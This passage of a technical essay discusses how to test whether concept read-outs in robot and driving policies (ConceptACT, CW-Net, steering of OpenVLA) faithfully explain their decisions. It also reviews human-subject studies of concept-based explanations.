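This is a selected case, and an appendix gives one more for each of the other tasks. The paper does not report how many errors a single correction would fix. The researchers also used the correct skill to choose which concept to edit. They found the path to that skill that shared the most steps with the mistaken path, and changed the concept where the two paths separated. An operator who can see the bread might find the same error without this procedure, but would have more trouble finding less obvious ones.

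An operator reading such a screen also needs to see the thresholds, because the concept values alone are easy to misread. The tree treated a value of 0.555 as "no", although it looks like a weak "yes". In the food task, the threshold for "cabinet door open" was only 0.29, so a value of 0.30 would have counted as "yes".

The tree explains only which skill the robot chose. The controllers work from images and the robot's own state, so the tree doesn't explain the gripper's path. If the arm drops the bread on its way to the plate, the concepts may show that the robot chose the right skill, but not why the movement failed.

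### Steering without concept labels

Engineers can also change a robot's behaviour through concepts that nobody labelled in training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with OpenVLA and π0-FAST, two policies built on vision-language models. Each feed-forward layer in these policies outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and each vector can be converted into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The researchers selected vectors with high-scoring words related to a concept such as "slow", and set those vectors' weights to a fixed number while the policy was running.

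In simulation, the "fast" vectors made OpenVLA's gripper move 27.7% further on average than the "slow" ones. On a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, "low" produced the lowest paths and "slow" the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" had almost no effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast. Randomly chosen vectors had little effect, which supports the idea that the selected vectors' meaning mattered.

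In the speed test, the arm carried out only the ordinary actions, while the program recorded what each altered version would have done. The result therefore shows that steering changed the proposed movements, but not whether the robot could finish the task at the slower speed.

Steering gives better evidence of what influences the arm than an accurate concept prediction does, but it isn't a reliable read-out of the policy's concepts. A "slow" vector might combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and Häon and colleagues found that meanings could shift between models and tasks. Their concepts also describe movement, which is much closer to the policy's output than an object's colour is, so slowing an arm with an internal vector doesn't show that the same method could make the policy treat a red cube as yellow.

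### A test for ConceptACT

Karalus and Schwenker do not report intervening on ConceptACT's predicted concepts. Their sorting task would be well suited to such an intervention, because red cubes belong in Area A and yellow cubes in Area B under both versions of the rule.

An engineer should first swap the real object, placing a red cube and then a yellow cube at the same spot and angle. If both go to the same area, the policy isn't sorting these cubes by colour, so there is no colour-based choice to explain with the colour weights. The reason may be that the training data had no red cubes. If the red cube goes to A and the yellow one to B, colour affects the choice, and the remaining tests can show by which route.

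The next step is to put the red cube back and force the colour weights to yellow. Changing the average on the screen would do nothing, so the engineer has to change the weights of all 602 tokens inside the concept layer and leave the original tokens as they were. If every token goes from entirely red to entirely yellow, the output for each token changes by the same vector:

$$\Delta Y_s=W_{\text{colour}}\,(v_{\text{yellow}}-v_{\text{red}}).$$

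Here $v$ is a colour's value vector and $W_{\text{colour}}$ is the part of the projection that handles colour. If this vector is zero, such a change can't affect the arm, and the engineer can confirm this without running the robot.

If the vector isn't zero, the engineer can start with recorded images. With the style variable set to zero, the same input always gives the same joint targets, so any difference must come from the forced weights. A good moment to test is when the gripper has just closed on the cube, before the arm turns. The predicted joint targets determine where the gripper will be two seconds later. Let $x(i,w)$ be that position along the line from Area A (0) to Area B (1), for an image of a cube of colour $i$ and colour weights taken from a cube of colour $w$. Then

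$$r=\frac{x(\text{red},\text{yellow})-x(\text{red},\text{red})}{x(\text{yellow},\text{yellow})-x(\text{red},\text{red})}$$

compares the effect of changing only the weights with the effect of changing the real cube. Suppose the position is 0.1 for a red cube, 0.9 for a yellow cube, and 0.3 for a red cube with yellow weights. Then $r$ is 0.25, so changing the weights alone has a quarter of the effect of changing the cube. A value near 1 would mean that the weights are enough to produce the whole change, and a value near 0 that they have almost no effect on their own.

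The engineer can then let the arm move. The policy makes a new prediction every two seconds, so the engineer keeps the weights at yellow for the whole attempt. If the arm now takes the red cube to B, its choice of area depends on the colour weights.

If the arm doesn't change course when the engineer forces "yellow", the result is harder to interpret if the training labels included the target area. The layer predicts all its concept classes in parallel, so forcing "yellow" doesn't change a prediction of "Area A", which could keep sending the arm there. The engineer should therefore also force the target alone, and then both together. If the arm follows the target but not the colour, an operator can redirect the robot through its concepts, but can't explain its choice by citing "red".

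#### Values the policy has never encountered

Forcing the weights can also disturb the policy in ways unrelated to colour. If ConceptACT normally gives yellow cubes a weight of 0.8, with small differences between tokens, its decoder was never trained on a weight of exactly 1 at every token. The arm might miss the area or stop halfway for that reason alone. It would help to keep the forced weights within the range found in training, as Koh and colleagues did with their bird classifier.

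For the robot, a better choice is to record all the colour weights from a real yellow cube at the same spot and angle, then insert them while the policy processes the red cube. The weights are then realistic, but their combination with the red cube's tokens isn't, because the layer normally computes the weights from those tokens and would never produce yellow weights from a red cube. No choice of forced values can remove this conflict completely.

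Control tests can show how much disruption from inserting the weights matters. Inserting weights from another recording of a red cube should change almost nothing. Weights from a recording of a green cube should also leave the target at A, if the rule in the appendix's equation is correct. If the arm goes to B only with yellow weights and still places the cube cleanly, disruption is an unlikely explanation. If the arm behaves erratically with all three, the test gives little evidence about colour.

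#### Removing each route

Engineers could also remove the concept output by setting the colour blend to zero or, more mildly, by replacing it with its average over the training images, which is closer to what the decoder normally receives. If the robot sorts as well as before, it doesn't need the blend. But it might still use the blend when available and rely on the original tokens when it is removed. Forcing the weights to yellow could then change the target even if removing the blend does not. If sorting gets worse while grasping stays the same, the blend probably helps the policy choose an area. If both get worse, the removal may have disrupted the policy in general.

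To test whether the arm follows the colour weights, the engineer can keep the red cube's weights and replace the original tokens on the bypass path with those from a yellow cube at the same spot. If the arm goes to A, it follows the weights even when the tokens indicate yellow; if it goes to B, the tokens have the stronger influence. Removing the whole bypass path would be much less informative, because the decoder would lose most of what it needs to locate the cube, and the arm would almost certainly fail whether or not it uses the colour weights.

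The main results could combine as follows, assuming that the real red cube goes to A and the real yellow cube to B.

| Red cube, yellow weights | Yellow cube's tokens, red weights | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | The colour weights determine the area |
| A | B | The original tokens determine the area |
| B | B | Either source can send the cube to B |
| A | A | The policy sends the cube to B only if both sources indicate yellow |
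| Erratic movement | Erratic movement | The altered inputs may be too unfamiliar to interpret |

Only the first result would be evidence that the colour on the robot's screen explains its choice. Even then, the colour weights could carry other information, such as the cube's position. Inserting weights from yellow cubes at several other spots would test this. If the weights carry only colour, the target should stay at B wherever the yellow cube was.

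Karalus and Schwenker trained ten policies per method in their main comparison. Engineers should test each policy separately, because one might depend on the concept blends while another, trained on the same recordings, does not.

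## Whether people understand the robot better

Even if those tests show that the colour weights determine where ConceptACT puts the cube, seeing the weights may add little for a person beside the robot, who can already see that the cube is red. The read-out helps only if it lets people do something they couldn't do by watching the arm, such as predict its next action, work out why it failed, or stop it in time.

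A display can help with one of these tasks but not another. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the cause was an error in locating the bowl or a decision to close too early. Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that reports an early closing decision if the internal feature for closing the gripper is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not. An engineer can use that diagnosis to look for a remedy, while an operator ready to stop the robot mainly needs the monitor's alarm.

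Researchers also use different tests for whether people can predict an agent's actions and whether they can identify why it failed. In the study of *RACCER* (2023), a method for explaining reinforcement-learning agents, people saw ten situations per agent and then predicted its actions, and were right 76% of the time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people, 37 of whom received explanations, had to identify why an agent in a game had failed. A good result on either test wouldn't guarantee a good result on the other.

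### A concept display in a self-driving car

The most relevant evidence for a machine that moves among people comes from a self-driving car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) wrapped a layer of named concepts around a deep motion planner, the network that chooses the car's path. The resulting concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, displays the probabilities of concepts such as "approaching pedestrians" while the car drives. The safety driver, who is there to take over if necessary, can compare them with what is happening on the road.

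The planner learned from 80 hours of human driving by inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike behaviour cloning, this method looks for a reward function that gives the demonstrator's choices high scores, and a planner can then choose the path that scores best. In the common maximum-entropy form, with candidate paths $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$ and a learned reward $r_\theta$, the model gives path $i$ the probability

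$$P(\tau_i)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}},$$

and training raises the probability of the path the human took. With a fixed set of candidates, this is the same softmax and cross-entropy that train a colour head, with paths in place of colours.

The planner learned what good driving is from human examples, so it is an imitator in the broad sense, but it is not a behaviour-cloning policy like ACT. Results from the car are also easier to apply to the sorting robot's choice between two areas than to the joint targets that move its gripper.

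In the main version of CW-Net, the planner's decision depends on the concept predictions. In the parallel version, the decision does not use them, as with a concept head. Kenny and colleagues describe their explanations as causally faithful. The architecture can support that description only for the main version, and even there, a concept that feeds into the decision may not be what determined a particular manoeuvre.

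In simulation, adding the concepts changed average driving performance by less than 1%. This average was taken over ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence of how the car performs in rare situations.

The concept predictions were poor. Kenny and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 54%, a recall of 77% and an F1 score of 0.31. Precision was 23%, so more than three-quarters of the network's concept detections were wrong.

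We can roughly estimate how useful the display is to a driver by treating the averages as if they described one typical concept. That concept would be present in about 16% of scenes. The network would mark it as present in 77% of the scenes that contained it and in about 50% of those that didn't. Seeing the concept on the display would therefore raise the chance that it was really there from 16% to 23%. A program that always answered "absent" would be right 84% of the time. The real concepts surely vary, so some are probably much better than this and others worse.

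### What the drivers and the public learned

Kenny and colleagues then used CW-Net on a real car. They describe three cases on the road in which the safety driver was wrong about why the car behaved as it did, and the concepts indicated a different reason. They report that CW-Net's explanations helped drivers understand the car better, so that they could better predict what it would do and adjust their own behaviour. Nature published a revised version of the paper in September 2026.

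In MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny says the display gives people feedback they can use to test the car during deployment. This seems to me the best argument for the method. A driver who sees an unexpected concept when the car brakes can form a hypothesis and check it on the next lap. The car's behaviour on that lap is evidence even if the displayed concept was wrong.

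Kenny and colleagues also tested 120 people, who rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken explanation. This measures diagnosis indirectly. Suppose a car stops beside some traffic cones, the driver blames the cones, and the screen shows "stopped vehicle ahead". Anyone who believes the screen will agree less with the driver, even if the screen is wrong and the car stopped for some third reason. The ratings show whether an explanation changed people's minds, but the researchers have to establish separately that it changed them for the better.

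The researchers considered whether the named concept caused the car's behaviour in the cases they used, and left out a fourth case because it did not. That was reasonable if they wanted to find out whether correct explanations help, but it means the study did not test how people are affected by incorrect ones, which a driver with this display would sometimes receive. One of the three remaining cases, involving the concept CLOSE, used the parallel version, in which the concepts do not feed the decision. At most two cases therefore show people benefiting from concepts that did.

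According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the developers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. It also notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. This delay matters a great deal when a collision is imminent, but little when someone has an afternoon to learn the car's habits.

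### How poor predictions can help

A difference in test material partly explains how concepts with a precision of 23% could help people. The 23% is an average over concepts and many scenes, while the human results come from three selected cases, so the display could be right in those three and wrong in most others.

The concept scores also measure how well the predicted concepts match what is on the road, but a person trying to predict the car needs to know what the planner is responding to. For example, a planner might mistake a parked trailer for a cyclist and slow down. If the display shows "cyclist", this counts as an error, but it helps the driver by explaining why the car slowed and suggesting that it will slow again at the next trailer. A concept predictor that was always right about the road would not have revealed the planner's mistake.

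This argument is limited because a false "cyclist" can also come from a weak classifier that has nothing to do with why the car slowed. We would expect low precision in both cases, and only intervening on the concept can distinguish them.

Drivers can also see the road themselves, so they can easily dismiss "approaching pedestrians" on an empty motorway. They may also pay more attention to a probability that jumps just as the car brakes than to one that is always high. Their judgement can therefore be better than the concept scores suggest, at least when they have time to make it.

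Better predictions are still not evidence that the explanation is faithful. If the sorting robot has only a concept head, a person who knows the rule and reads "yellow, cube" will still correctly predict Area B, because the screen and the arm both respond to the same cube. If the screen wrongly shows "yellow" for a red cube, the person will predict B, but the arm will go to A.

### Concepts as decision support

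The largest study of people using concept bottleneck models, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), suggests more modest benefits. It tested classifiers, not robots. After exclusions, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and another 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The model used six concepts in each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

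Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The researchers chose eight items that the model got right and two that it got wrong. Each person worked in one of four conditions, with the following average accuracy.

| What participants received | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the detected concepts | 83% | 82% |
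| The same, with concepts they could switch on or off | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not significant. With sparrows, only the two kinds of help that included concepts were significantly better than no help, and neither was significantly better than the model's answer alone. The model was right on 80% of the items, so someone who copied its answers would have done nearly as well as the best groups.

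Concepts would help a robot's operator most when the robot is wrong, but the two tasks gave different results on the model's mistakes. On misclassified emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. The sparrow task showed no such advantage. The published averages imply that people who saw fixed concepts were right on only about half of the misclassified birds, compared with roughly 69% for people with no help. Those estimates rest on rounded figures and few items, and Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences on these birds. Still, the estimates don't support the idea that showing concepts is enough to make people notice a mistake.

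Changing the concepts may help more. With sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts but only 5% of the correct ones, as the designers of such models hope people will. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. With emails, where people may disagree about whether a message has an "operational tone", changing concepts made no difference to accuracy.

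About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the model's answer alone, but the remaining people may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. I don't find this fully convincing, because extra effort could easily help more in an unfamiliar task with visible features.

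The instructions may also explain the benefit of concepts. The email instructions gave people in the two concept conditions, but not the others, a list of the six concepts with a definition of each and the class it indicated. If the sparrow instructions did the same, those participants learned which features distinguish the species before they saw any detections. Testing a group that received the list without the detections would show how much of the improvement came from the list.

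Bogani and colleagues also warned participants that the model could give different answers for the same displayed concepts, because it used the strength of each detection, while the screen showed each concept only as on or off. So even with a strict bottleneck, people did not see everything the answer depended on.

An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data covered cases where the model's answer was right but some of its concepts were wrong. As the number of wrong concepts grew, people seemed to reject the right answer more often when the concepts were fixed, but not when they could change them. The difference between the two trends was barely significant ($p=0.042$), and neither trend was clear on its own. If this result holds up, inaccurate concepts can make people distrust a good decision. For example, someone could stop a robot arm that was about to place the cube correctly.

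An earlier, smaller study found the opposite problem. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave twelve dermatology specialists and trainees a model that was correct on 70% of the test's skin images. When the participants left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, which suggests that they trusted it too much. When they changed concepts, they had agreed with its original answer only 66% of the time. The paper interprets this as better-calibrated trust, but doctors probably change concepts mostly when they already doubt the answer, so the doubt may have come before the changes.

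Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a model. People made better choices when they saw the model's concepts than when they saw only its suggested move. Letting them change the concepts brought no significant further improvement.

The participants in these studies answered questions about an email, a bird, a patient or a hand of cards, whereas a robot's operator has to answer questions about the robot itself. Concepts can help people identify a bird by drawing attention to its striped chest, even if the model ignores that feature. They help an operator understand the robot only if they are connected to what it does. The operator also has the advantage of immediate feedback, such as seeing a cube in the wrong area. Bogani and colleagues deliberately withheld such feedback from their participants.

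### Learning to play from an agent's explanations

Game-playing agents are closer to robots because they choose one action after another. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) had people play three games, watch an agent well trained by reinforcement learning, with or without explanations, and then play three more games. In Connect 4, a typical explanation was that column 4 was a good move because it "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row".

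In that game, 75 people took part across five conditions. Those who saw concept explanations improved more than those who saw no information about the agent's move, the move alone, or the move with its estimated value. In Lunar Lander, where the player fires small engines to land a spacecraft, 105 people took part across seven conditions. Ordinary concept explanations didn't lead to significant improvement. They helped only after Das and colleagues removed the less urgent concepts and combined repeated explanations into one, such as a single instruction to alternate the engines for the next four steps. If a robot reported concepts like "grasped" or "above Area A" at every timestep, its reports would probably need similar editing.

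The explanations came from a separate network that matched each situation and move to a prewritten sentence, without using the agent's reasons for the move. "Center dominance" is a good reason to play column 4 whether or not the agent played there for that reason, so a beginner who reads it learns something true about Connect 4. The network's explanations were wrong about 14% of the time in this game, yet people who read them improved about as much as those who read the correct ones.

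I think this is the clearest demonstration that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Unfaithful explanations do no harm when they are used to teach a game, but they could be dangerous when a person is supervising a robot. Someone who has seen many sensible explanations will expect the robot to keep behaving sensibly, even in situations where its real reasons lead it to act differently.

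### Studies that could expose an unfaithful read-out

Testing people on randomly chosen scenes will usually fail to show that a robot ignores the colour it displays. Suppose a robot always sorts cubes correctly through its bypass path, and the colour on its screen is right in 95% of scenes. People who follow the screen will predict the robot's choice correctly about 95% of the time, although the arm never uses the displayed colour. In a test with 40 scenes, only two on average would reveal the difference. Researchers should therefore look for scenes in which the displayed colour is wrong and make them a large part of the test.

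These are also the only scenes in which an attentive observer learns anything new from the colour read-out. If the screen shows "yellow" for a red cube, the operator gets a useful warning when the concept affects the arm's actions and a false alarm when it doesn't.

A second approach is to give the robot a flaw that the researchers know about. They could train a policy on recordings in which every object from the far edge of the table went to Area B, confirm that it sorts by position, and attach an accurate concept head. Half the participants would watch the robot with the read-out and half without it. Then all would predict where it will put a red cube from the far edge. If the arm goes to B but people with the read-out choose A more often than people without it, the read-out has made their understanding worse. The researchers should repeat the test with a policy that does sort by colour,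 where a good read-out ought to help.

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) used a simpler kind of planted fault. The experimenters secretly overrode a reinforcement-learning agent's decision at ten timesteps and asked participants to report the abnormal decisions. This tests whether people notice that something is wrong, but it would not by itself show whether they know why, because an override comes from outside the policy.

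Studies that test how a read-out works in practice also need to show people errors, about as often as the actual network makes them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm after it explained which part of the task it had not learned properly. The explanation was always correct by design, so the researchers could measure its value without prediction errors affecting the result. A future study could also show a further group values recorded from a different scene. If that group becomes as confident in its predictions as people who see the real read-out, the confidence comes from having a display, regardless of what it shows.

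People who can change the concepts might discover a disconnected read-out themselves, but they may not make enough changes. In Furby and colleagues' study of skin images, 14 of 93 changes (about 15%) altered the model's answer. If each change independently had a 15% chance of altering the answer, a person who made three changes to a working bottleneck would see no effect 61% of the time. After twenty changes, that would fall to 4%. With the sorting robot, researchers could reduce the number of changes needed by telling people which change should affect its decision, such as red to yellow for a cube.

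Participants should also explain their predictions. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes this as a teaching method, together with demonstrations of the robot behaving suboptimally. In a test of a read-out, explanations would distinguish a participant who predicts B "because the cube is yellow" from one who has noticed that everything from the far edge goes to B. Both may predict correctly while the cube stays in its current position, but only one will still do so after it moves.

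A test of whether the read-out helps people decide when to take over has to run in real time. Researchers would measure how often people stop the robot before a mistake, how often they stop it needlessly, and how long they take, with and without the read-out. ACT carries out about two seconds of movement between camera observations, so an operator who needs three seconds to interpret four colour probabilities may understand the mistake too late to prevent it.
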